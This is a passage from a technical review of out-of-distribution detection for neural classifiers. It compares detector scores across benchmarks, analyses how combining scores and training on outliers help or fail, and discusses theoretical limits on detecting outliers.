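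*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared twenty scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a large pretrained vision transformer that was then fine-tuned. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with either its own classes or its broader superclasses) and Tiny ImageNet.

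The outlier datasets were grouped into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. Unlike the ImageNet groups in *OpenOOD v1.5*, these groups don't depend on how well detectors perform, but they do depend on CLIP. In its feature space, house numbers are at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet.

One of their two main measures, AUGRC, is the average share of all inputs that are accepted failures as a detector accepts more and more inputs, starting with the most normal-looking. In tests of OOD detection, every outlier is a failure. If four inputs rank in the order correct, outlier, correct, outlier, the shares after each acceptance are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which average 0.25. A perfect ranking would give 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, which average 0.19.

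Even a perfect detector has an AUGRC above zero, and the minimum rises with the proportion of outliers. So the best AUGRCs for CIFAR-10, 88 on Textures and 287 on SVHN (on the paper's scale), do not show that SVHN was harder. Within a single test, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tested which differences in rank were statistically significant, so they report groups of leading scores instead of a single winner. They single out the following scores.

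| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching misclassified ID inputs | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy and two other entropy scores |
| Near outliers | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
| Mid outliers | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Far outliers | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |

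CTM compares the direction of an input's features with a typical direction for each class. fDBD estimates how far the features are from the decision boundaries, and NNGuide combines the classifier's outputs with similarity to nearby training inputs. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the network, and kernel PCA measures reconstruction error in a way that allows for curved classes.

On VGG-13, what the researchers call geometry-aware scores overtook logit scores as the outliers became more distant and the number of classes grew. The geometry-aware scores NNGuide and fDBD use the classifier's outputs as well as its features, so the result doesn't simply show that distance works better than confidence. The comparison also included ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but the researchers don't name it among the leading scores.

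### Why the order might change

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse, a pattern that can emerge late in training. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector lines up with that class's mean.

With C classes, full collapse gives any two class means, measured from the average of all the features, a cosine similarity of −1/(C−1). For the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, this is −0.005, so the means are almost at right angles. An ID input has a cosine of nearly 1 with the mean of its own class. An outlier halfway between two class means has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so CTM can detect it easily.

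VGG-13 was close to neural collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where CTM and NNGuide did well. On CIFAR-100, its weights and class means were less well aligned, and fDBD was also among the best detectors. The vision transformer showed weaker collapse on every dataset, which would explain why comparing features with class means helped less.

The explanation assumes that outliers fall into the gaps between classes. If a network gives an unseen class the same features as a known one, collapse doesn't help, and S would still have a cosine of 1 with a class mean.

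The experiment also can't show that architecture caused the difference, because the transformer was pretrained and VGG-13 was not. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that they did not thoroughly check whether the pretraining data included the outlier classes.

The number of classes also affected how often Monte Carlo dropout helped. This method approximates a Bayesian classifier with relatively little compute by switching off random units and averaging the predictions over many passes, 50 in this case. With the best score chosen separately for each condition, dropout gave a better AUGRC in one of nine tests for CIFAR-10, five of nine for CIFAR-100 and all nine for Tiny ImageNet, though many of the differences were small.

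The kind of image also affects how well detectors work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite *OpenMIBOOD*, which tested 24 detectors on medical images and found that scores based on features mostly beat those based on probabilities. ViM, which often does well on natural photographs, gave inconsistent results on the medical images.

### The same architecture with different training

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture and training data constant by testing 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight outlier datasets fell into four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and clothing) and synthetic.

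They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor and combination of factors explained. The category of outlier explained the most, 34.2%. The interaction between network and detector came next at 21.1%, meaning that a change of training recipe helped some detectors and hurt others. This was far more than either the network or the detector explained alone. Without the near outliers, which were hard for every detector, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%.

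These shares depend on the test set. Handwritten digits are very different from ImageNet photographs, so including them makes the category of outlier look more important than it would if the test set had only harder outliers.

Some training methods that improve accuracy make outliers harder to detect. MixUp, for example, trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the maximum logit, so ID inputs and outliers overlap more. Performance dropped most for scores that rely on the logits or on particular activation patterns.

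Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.08, which is better evidence that extra accuracy stopped helping than that it did much harm.

SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing a score, had the best mean rank across the 56 networks. That rank was only 5.15 out of 21, so other detectors often beat it. SCALE and the related ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, did best or nearly best on networks trained with the standard recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that developers tuned such methods to that kind of network.

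GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations at many layers, had a mean rank of 6.54 and varied less. With non-standard training, its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than with the standard recipe, and fDBD's was 2.2 points lower. The researchers recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics for networks with unusual training.

### Misclassified ID inputs

A ranking can also change when the network and the outliers stay the same, because benchmarks differ in how they handle misclassified ID inputs. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for ID images that the classifier got right and ones it got wrong.

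| Score | Correct ID images against outliers | Misclassified ID images against outliers | Correct against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax confidence was the best of the three at separating outliers from correctly classified images. It was much worse at separating outliers from misclassified images, which often have low confidence too. GRAM did not distinguish between correctly classified and misclassified images.

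AUROC on all ID images is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 76% accuracy, it would be about 0.85 for softmax confidence, 0.88 for nearest neighbours and 0.90 for GRAM. Softmax confidence therefore falls from first to last when a benchmark includes the classifier's mistakes among the ID images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave these mistakes out of their OOD tests, which probably favours scores based on the logits.

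Both choices are valid, depending on the user's goal. Alarms for familiar objects that the classifier mislabels are useful to someone who wants to avoid wrong predictions, but not to someone who wants to find new classes.

### New classes without a change of style

Rankings also change on ImageNet-OOD, where new classes appear in a familiar style. Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on it and on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source. They scored each detector on new-class detection, where every ID image should pass, and on failure detection, where the detector should also flag ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The AUROCs below, for seven of the detectors, are averages over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

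| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

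ASH, which prunes and rescales activations, beat softmax confidence by 0.055 on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH did slightly worse than softmax confidence, and no detector beat softmax confidence by more than 0.009. Softmax confidence was the best of the nine detectors at failure detection.

Even the maximum logit's small gain had little to do with outliers. Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost exactly as softmax confidence did, but rated misclassified ID images as more normal. This difference improves its score on new-class detection and lowers its score on failure detection.

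The two outlier datasets differ in more than style. Yang and colleagues removed all classes of living things from ImageNet-OOD to avoid ambiguous labels, so its new classes may also be harder or easier to detect for other reasons. For a better comparison, a second experiment used ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of known classes. Yang and colleagues grouped the images by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a separate network that had not trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the new classes.

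The effect can be strong for sketches. When Yang and colleagues treated sketches of known classes as ID and ImageNet-OOD photographs as outliers, every detector did worse than chance. AUROC was 0.464 for softmax confidence, 0.307 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.263 for nearest neighbours. The detectors tended to rate a photograph of an unknown object as more normal than a sketch of a known one. The same behaviour would count as success on a benchmark that treated the sketches as outliers.

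Some of this sensitivity does not depend on learning. With random, untrained ResNet-50 networks, detectors tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, while their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 0.5. Yang and colleagues regard any response as a failure, since an untrained network has learned no distribution. Their argument is less convincing for distance scores, because the reference features still come from ImageNet images, and blurred images differ from those.

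The poor results for nearest neighbours contrast with the AUROC of about 0.88 that Krumpl and colleagues reported for the same kind of score. Half of the outlier categories in their average were extreme or synthetic images. The two results are compatible if digits and artificial patterns are much easier to detect by distance in feature space than new objects photographed in a familiar style.

### The missing comparison with topological detectors

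Neither 2026 benchmark includes a detector based on persistent homology. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares such detectors with current logit and distance scores on the same natural outliers.

The closest studies each lack part of the comparison. In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang tested pTU on batches of images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and converted to grey. Their main experiments did not compare pTU with a kernel test or with any logit or distance score. Their house-number network was only 70.4% accurate, so the results give little evidence of how the method would work with a strong classifier.

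*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* uses persistence lifetimes alongside other geometric measures of the features to predict a network's robustness, not to flag individual outliers. Kaleche's comparison with statistics that are faster to compute used artificially altered text embeddings.

It is therefore unknown whether topological detectors catch natural outliers that good logit and distance scores miss. To test the claim in *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference* that TU complements logit scores, researchers would need to run all the detectors on the same network and record which outliers each one missed. An average AUROC would not be enough, because two detectors with the same average may miss different outliers.

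### Comparisons on text

The 2023 experiment by Pollano and colleagues is still the most direct comparison of topological and ordinary features for language models. It used both Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, so the results show whether the features or the distance formula mattered more. The AUROCs for pretrained BERT were as follows.

| Outliers | Topology, nearest neighbours | Topology, Mahalanobis | Embedding, nearest neighbours | Embedding, Mahalanobis |
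|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.799 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.572 | 0.563 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Business news | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.580 | 0.638 |

In Pollano and colleagues' experiments, changing the distance formula altered AUROC by at most 0.12. Replacing topological features with embeddings changed it by as much as 0.33, and which worked better depended on the outliers. This agrees with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's conclusion that the features matter more than the scoring rule, but Pollano and colleagues did not test any logit score.

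The embeddings' weakness on film reviews may also be specific to BERT. Pollano and colleagues cite earlier work in which embeddings from RoBERTa, a closely related model, detected outliers almost perfectly without fine-tuning.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) compares entropy and Mahalanobis distance with a new score from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's activations using a small number of learned features at a time. The researchers call this score an energy, but it is not the log-sum-exp of the logits. They trained one linear classifier on each signal to distinguish ID texts from outliers. The new score worked better than entropy and at least as well as Mahalanobis distance, and its advantage was clearest on less obvious outliers.

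However, all three classifiers learned from labelled outliers. In another test, the outliers were texts with a single-letter typo in 80% of the words, which is a covariate shift rather than a semantic one.

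## Combining signals, and the outliers no combination detects

In the running example, softmax confidence catches Q and misses P and R, while distance from the pooled mean catches P and R and misses Q. A detector that uses both signals could catch all three, depending on how it combines them, but each added signal also adds its own false alarms.

### The cost of another detector

The simplest way to combine detectors is to flag an input if any of them flags it. Suppose four detectors each reject 5% of ID inputs and their false alarms are independent. An ID input passes all four with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, so together they reject 18.5% of ID inputs. The total would be 5% if all four rejected the same inputs, and 20% if no two rejected the same one.

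To bring the total back to 5%, four independent detectors can each reject only 1.27% of ID inputs. If we can't assume independence, the Bonferroni correction allows each detector 1.25% (5% divided by four), which always keeps the total at or below 5%.

Stricter thresholds let more outliers through. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID inputs and outliers, and outliers score 2 lower on average. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it catches 64% of the outliers. If we add three independent detectors that cannot distinguish these outliers from ID inputs, the four together catch only 43% at the same overall false-alarm rate. Combining therefore helps only when the new detectors catch enough outliers that the existing ones miss to offset those lost to stricter thresholds.

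### Adding scores

Most methods add the scores instead. Scores have different scales, so a detector first subtracts each score's mean on ID data and divides by its standard deviation. The table shows these standardized scores in the running example for negative energy and the squared distance from the pooled mean, with the sign of the distance reversed so that high values indicate normal inputs. A threshold of about −2.0 on the sum accepts 95% of ID inputs. The last column shows the result of flagging an input if either detector rejects it, with each set to reject 2.5% of ID inputs.

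| Point | Energy | Distance | Sum | Decision from the sum | Decision if either can flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (12, 0) | +9.0 | −8.0 | +1.0 | Accept | Flag |
| Q (0, 0) | −2.8 | +1.3 | −1.5 | Accept | Flag |
| R (3, 4) | 0.0 | −9.7 | −9.7 | Flag | Flag |
| S (3, 0) | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | Accept | Accept |

The sum misses two outliers that one of its component scores detects. P's distance from the mean is eight standard deviations too high, but its energy score is nine standard deviations on the normal side, so the two scores cancel.

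Summing scores works better than thresholding each one separately when an input looks slightly abnormal in several ways. If two independent scores are both normally distributed and an input is 1.8 standard deviations low on each, the sum flags it at a 5% false-alarm rate. Separate thresholds with the same overall rate would miss it, because at least one score would have to be 1.95 standard deviations low.

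A developer can also learn a weight for each score by training a small classifier on ID inputs and outliers, but the weights then depend on those outliers. For any combined score, learned or not, the developer can set the threshold directly on held-out ID inputs, which accounts for any dependence between the individual scores.

### Multiple testing

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats each score as a separate statistical test. It converts each score to a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the score is compared with the scores of held-out ID inputs. If 19 of 999 held-out inputs score no higher than the new input, its p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02.

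The framework then uses an algorithm inspired by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In its standard form, this procedure sorts K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 · i/K. With four scores, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and the detector flags the input if any p-value is at or below its limit. For example, it flags an input with p-values 0.020, 0.023, 0.40 and 0.70 because the second is below 0.025. The Bonferroni correction would accept this input because all four p-values are above 0.0125.

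The false-alarm rate is 5% if the tests are independent. If four tests are dependent, it could be as high as 5% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 10.4%. Scores from one network are rarely independent, since they all come from the same features.

Dependence also affects Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. If a developer includes the same detector twice, Fisher's method rejects 9.3% of ID inputs when it should reject 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) found a related problem when one detector tests many inputs. The p-values are all computed from the same held-out inputs, so they are dependent and Fisher's method is invalid.

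### A detector with four signals

Kaur and colleagues designed a combination around their five types of outlier. It is a weighted sum of four signals:

- The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with either a shared or a class-wise covariance.
- The reconstruction error from each class's principal components.
- The softmax confidence, with the option of ODIN's temperature and pixel shifts.
- A measure of how the input's nearest neighbours are arranged. The detector averages their offsets from the input along each dimension, then measures how unusual this average is for the closest class.

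A logistic classifier learned the weights without real outliers. It was trained to separate in-distribution images from copies altered with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the image classifier's error. The altered images lie close to the training data, so the weights that best detect them may not be the best for detecting an unfamiliar class.

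On the half-moon data, where every single detector missed at least one cluster, they added simpler versions of the signals one at a time:

| Signals | TNR |
|---|---|
| Label agreement among nearest neighbours | 15% |
| Adding distance from the pooled mean | 54.09% |
| Adding reconstruction error | 95.91% |
| Adding softmax confidence | 99.55% |

Distance from the pooled mean alone caught 39.09% of the outliers. Since 15% and 39.09% add up to exactly 54.09%, the two signals probably caught entirely different outliers. Softmax confidence alone caught 60.91% but added less than four percentage points when added last, because the other signals already caught most of them.

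The gains were smaller on photographs. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the combination raised TNR on SVHN house numbers from 72.89% for Mahalanobis distance to 85.90%. On Tiny ImageNet, TNR rose from 94.26% to 95.19%, and AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.970.

When the network was a DenseNet trained on SVHN, the combination did worse than Mahalanobis distance. TNR fell from 99.85% to 98.02% on ImageNet pictures and from 99.99% to 99.74% on LSUN scenes. The share of ImageNet pictures that passed as normal therefore rose about thirteenfold, from 0.15% to 1.98%. Kaur and colleagues also list CIFAR-10 outliers as an exception to the generally good results.

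The comparison does not isolate the effect of combining signals, because the Mahalanobis detector, unlike the combined one, shifted each image's pixels before scoring it. Still, when a single detector already catches nearly every outlier, we expect extra signals to add mostly noise.

In further tests, Kaur and colleagues learned the weights from a small sample of the real outliers and used only the network's final features. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected 84.34% of LSUN scenes, compared with 71.89% for the best single score. But it detected only 38.78% of the pictures of sea, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble known classes, even though the sample included some of them. On STL-10, whose images closely resemble CIFAR-10's, it detected 15.29%, slightly less than softmax confidence did (15.64%).

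### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that some outliers are easy to detect from the features and hard to detect from the logits, while for others it is the reverse. Their method, virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary class to the classifier's output. The calculation, which *In or Out?* (2023) gives in full, has five steps:

1. Move the origin of feature space so that the logits no longer need an added constant.
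2. Find the principal space, made up of the directions along which the training features extend furthest from this origin.
3. Remove the part of the input's features that lies in the principal space. The remainder is the residual r.
4. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get the virtual logit, ℓ₀ = α‖r‖. The constant is the sum of the training inputs' maximum logits divided by the sum of their residual lengths, so that virtual and real logits have similar sizes.
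5. Add ℓ₀ to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the imaginary class is the outlier score.

Rearranging the softmax formula shows that this is another weighted sum. If p₀ is the probability of the imaginary class, then

log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = α‖r‖ − log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

The right-hand side is the scaled residual minus the negative energy, so an input with a large residual can still pass as in-distribution if its logits are high enough.

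In the running example, the principal space is the horizontal axis, the residual is the vertical coordinate, and α is about 11.3. The log-odds are −36 for P, −0.7 for Q, 36 for R and −9 for S. About 95% of ID inputs have log-odds below 14, so ViM flags only R. It misses Q, which energy catches, because Q has no residual and the score now varies among ID inputs mainly because their residuals vary. In a real network, the residual has many dimensions and its length varies less relative to its average, so the logits usually have more influence.

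### CORE

In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues use the direction of a residual instead of its length. Their residual is what remains after removing the part of the features along the predicted class's weight vector w:

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w, z⊥ = z − z∥

For each class, the method averages the residuals of some training inputs and keeps only the direction of the average, μ. It scores a new input by the cosine similarity between the input's residual and the μ of its predicted class.

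Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and μ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). An ID input with features (3, 1, 2) has a residual of (0, 1, 2), whose cosine with μ is 0.98. An outlier with features (3, 2, −1) has the same winning logit and a residual of the same length, so neither can separate the two inputs, but the cosine of its residual with μ is only 0.18.

CORE standardises the cosine and the negative energy using their means and standard deviations on ID data, then adds them. ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis distance to nearest-neighbour distance, and NNGuide multiplies energy by similarity to nearby training inputs. Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other detectors on five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for each network, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

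| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Residual direction alone | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 | 0.813 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.816 |
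| NNGuide | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |

CORE beat each of its two parts alone on every network, which is good evidence that they catch different outliers. It had the best average and ranked first on the three ImageNet networks, but ComboOOD was clearly better on CIFAR-100. CORE's average FPR95 was 59.2%, so on average more than half of the outliers passed as normal.

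The ImageNet comparison partly reflects how much training data each method received. The detectors had only about 13 images per class, which is enough to estimate one direction but hardly enough for a nearest-neighbour search. With all the training images, ComboOOD's AUROC on ViT-B rose from 0.712 to 0.837, while CORE's rose from 0.843 to 0.851.

With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the residual raised AUROC on house numbers from 0.835 to 0.895 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.792 to 0.774. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals of outliers very close to the training data can point in the same direction as those of ID inputs.

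They argue that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from orthogonal parts of the features. But orthogonal parts can still be statistically dependent, since one image property, such as blur, can affect both. Energy also uses the logits of the other classes, which can depend on the residual. The measured correlations between the two signals were weak but not zero, at 0.30 and 0.40.

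Low correlation between two scores does not by itself make them worth combining, because a random score is also uncorrelated with other scores but does not help detect outliers. On one test, ComboOOD's two parts had a correlation of −0.06 because its Mahalanobis distance performed at chance.

The sum can fail to flag an input with an abnormal residual, because very high energy can outweigh it, although Yang and colleagues describe the sum as flagging an input if either signal is abnormal. Taking the smaller of the two standardised scores would match that description more closely. They tested a smooth version of this, and its average AUROC was 0.838, slightly below the sum's 0.849. In these tests, adding up weak evidence seems to have mattered more than preventing one score from cancelling the other.

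In the running example, the residual could reveal R, but each class's residuals average to zero. CORE therefore has no typical direction to compare R's residual with, which leaves only the energy score. Even when a class has a typical direction, cosine ignores length, so an outlier much too far along that direction still has a cosine of 1.

### Less consistent gains on new classes

Li and colleagues tested whether combining features and logits helps in general. Their simplest combination, Hybrid-Add, adds the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax-confidence scores. On Textures, it outperformed both individual scores for some networks, so the two scores can miss different outliers. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage over one score alone. ViM also helped on Textures but did not consistently beat softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance elsewhere.

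These tests do not include CORE, which came out a year later, so they can't rule out that a better choice of signals would help. On the Swin-B network, CORE reached an AUROC of 0.831 on SSB-Hard, a set of ImageNet-like classes chosen to be difficult, compared with 0.791 for energy. But in the *CORE* paper's results, the hybrid ViM did worse than energy on ViT-B and no better on ResNet-18, which agrees with the finding that hybrids don't reliably help.

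The experiments suggest that combining scores improves average performance mainly by avoiding very poor results on particular datasets. A developer who doesn't know which outliers to expect may find this useful even if, on each dataset, some single score would have done better.

### Training on outliers

Combining scores leaves the features as they are. Outlier exposure changes the features by including outliers in training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

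L = average over ID images of CE(f(x), y) + 0.5 · average over outliers of CE(f(x′), uniform)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For outliers, it is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. To achieve this, the network has to learn features that distinguish the training outliers from the known classes. For example, if dogs are among the outliers, a network that used to give dogs and cats the same features is now trained to separate them.

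The training outliers came from TIN-597, a set of natural images. Training on them improved detection on most of six test datasets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. It didn't help with the handwritten digits in MNIST, probably because they look so different from the training images. Accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance.

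A developer can instead add an "unseen" class to the network and train it on outliers with that label. The probability that an input is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). The network learns to estimate this ratio, but with the distribution of the training outliers in place of p(x|OOD). The estimate can be good for similar outliers, but the training data do not determine it for outliers that resemble neither the training outliers nor the in-distribution data.

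This fits the earlier experiment, in which an extra class trained on cups and skyscrapers detected bottles but often missed hamsters. Li and colleagues compared BERT embeddings and found that bottles were closer to the training outliers, while hamsters were closer to the known classes. Some developers can collect examples of the outliers they expect, but Li and colleagues point out that unfamiliar situations are different each time for self-driving cars.

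### Outliers that defeat any given detector

Zhang and colleagues prove that every detector has some outliers on which it does no better than chance, even if it knows the ID distribution exactly. Their theorem covers any score that gives the same value to many different inputs. The proof constructs a new distribution that the score cannot distinguish from the ID one:

1. Draw an ID input and compute its score.
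2. Replace it with an input that has the same score, favouring some of the candidates over others.
3. Repeat. The new inputs have a different distribution from the ID data, but their scores have the same distribution.

A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs therefore rejects 5% of the new inputs too, and AUROC is 0.5.

Their example uses a two-dimensional standard normal distribution as the ID data and log density as the score. The density depends only on distance from the origin, so we can move each point anywhere on its circle around the origin without changing its score. If we move every point along its circle to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, the change is obvious in a plot, but neither log density nor typicality can distinguish the result from ID data.

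Adding scores shrinks the set of undetectable distributions but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the detector also uses the first coordinate, x₁. The points on the diagonal then become detectable, because the two scores together determine x₂ except for its sign. But if we take ID points and flip every negative x₂ to positive, neither score changes, so no combination of them detects the change.

We can construct outliers that a detector with a fixed threshold never catches. We draw ID inputs and keep only those that the detector accepts. The resulting distribution differs from the ID one, but the detector accepts every input from it. This works for any combination of signals, because every combination ultimately either accepts or flags each input.

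The theorem doesn't imply that one distribution defeats all detectors, since a detector that checks whether x₁ = x₂ would catch every point on the diagonal. The undetectable outliers may also not matter in practice. For example, few users would mind if a detector for cat photographs missed a distribution that contains only left-facing cats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to state which outliers a detector is meant to catch, because improving detection of some outliers worsens detection of others.

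The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that catches all outliers that never occur in ID data. An exact model of the ID distribution would catch them because it would give them a density of zero.

### When the features are the same

S is a more practical problem. It lies exactly at the centre of a known class, so softmax confidence, exact density, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours all accept it, as does the sum of energy and pooled distance. No other combination of these signals would detect it, because inputs with the same features also have the same logits. Any function of features and logits therefore gives such inputs the same score, whether it is a sum, a learned classifier or a vote among many detectors.

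An outlier's features rarely match an ID input's exactly, but the same argument applies when their distributions match. Suppose the features of an unseen class follow the same distribution as those of the right-hand class in the running example. A detector that rejects 95% of the unseen class must then reject 95% of the right-hand class, which is nearly half of all ID inputs.

A batch of inputs contains slightly more information than a single input. If a hundred inputs in a row appear to belong to the right-hand class, when only half normally do, a batch detector could flag the change in proportions. But a hundred genuine members of that class would look the same, so the detector couldn't distinguish them from inputs of a new class.

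In practice, the features of outliers and in-distribution inputs usually overlap only partly. The overlap was nearly complete for dogs shown to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which confused them with cats. When features overlap this much, a combination of signals can at best use whatever small differences remain.

### Information from outside the features

To detect an outlier like S, a detector needs information that the final features do not contain. One source is the network's earlier layers, which may still represent differences that later layers discard. Kaur and colleagues tested this with the weights learned from real outliers. These were the TNRs of their combined detector on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10:

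| Outliers | Final features | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.06% | 98.59% |
| Sea, road, bee and butterfly | 48.33% | 55% |
| STL-10 | 16% | 30.83% |

Earlier layers helped in every case, but the detector still missed almost half of the pictures of sea, roads, bees and butterflies. These pictures share many colours and textures with the known classes, so even early layers may respond to both similarly.

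A second model can help if it has learned different features. In another test by Kaur and colleagues, a detector based on contrastive learning caught 97.2% of house numbers, compared with 82.88% for their combination on an ordinary classifier. A model trained on a wider range of animals would probably detect dogs that another network mistakes for cats. But the second model will also miss some outliers, and two models trained on similar data may confuse the same classes.

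The raw input contains everything that any layer could use. Two different photographs differ in some pixels, so in principle a detector can tell them apart. But two photographs of the same cat also differ in their pixels, so the difficulty is deciding which differences matter. Density models trained on pixels respond strongly to smoothness, which is why they can rate images of house numbers as more normal than the photographs they learned from. Labelled outliers help by showing which differences to look for, but only for outliers like those in the sample.

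Sometimes even the raw input doesn't contain enough information to identify an outlier. If two species differ only in their DNA and a classifier was trained on just one of them, a photograph of the other could be identical to an ID image. No detector that uses only photographs could flag it without also flagging that ID image. Detecting it would take another kind of measurement, such as a genetic test.
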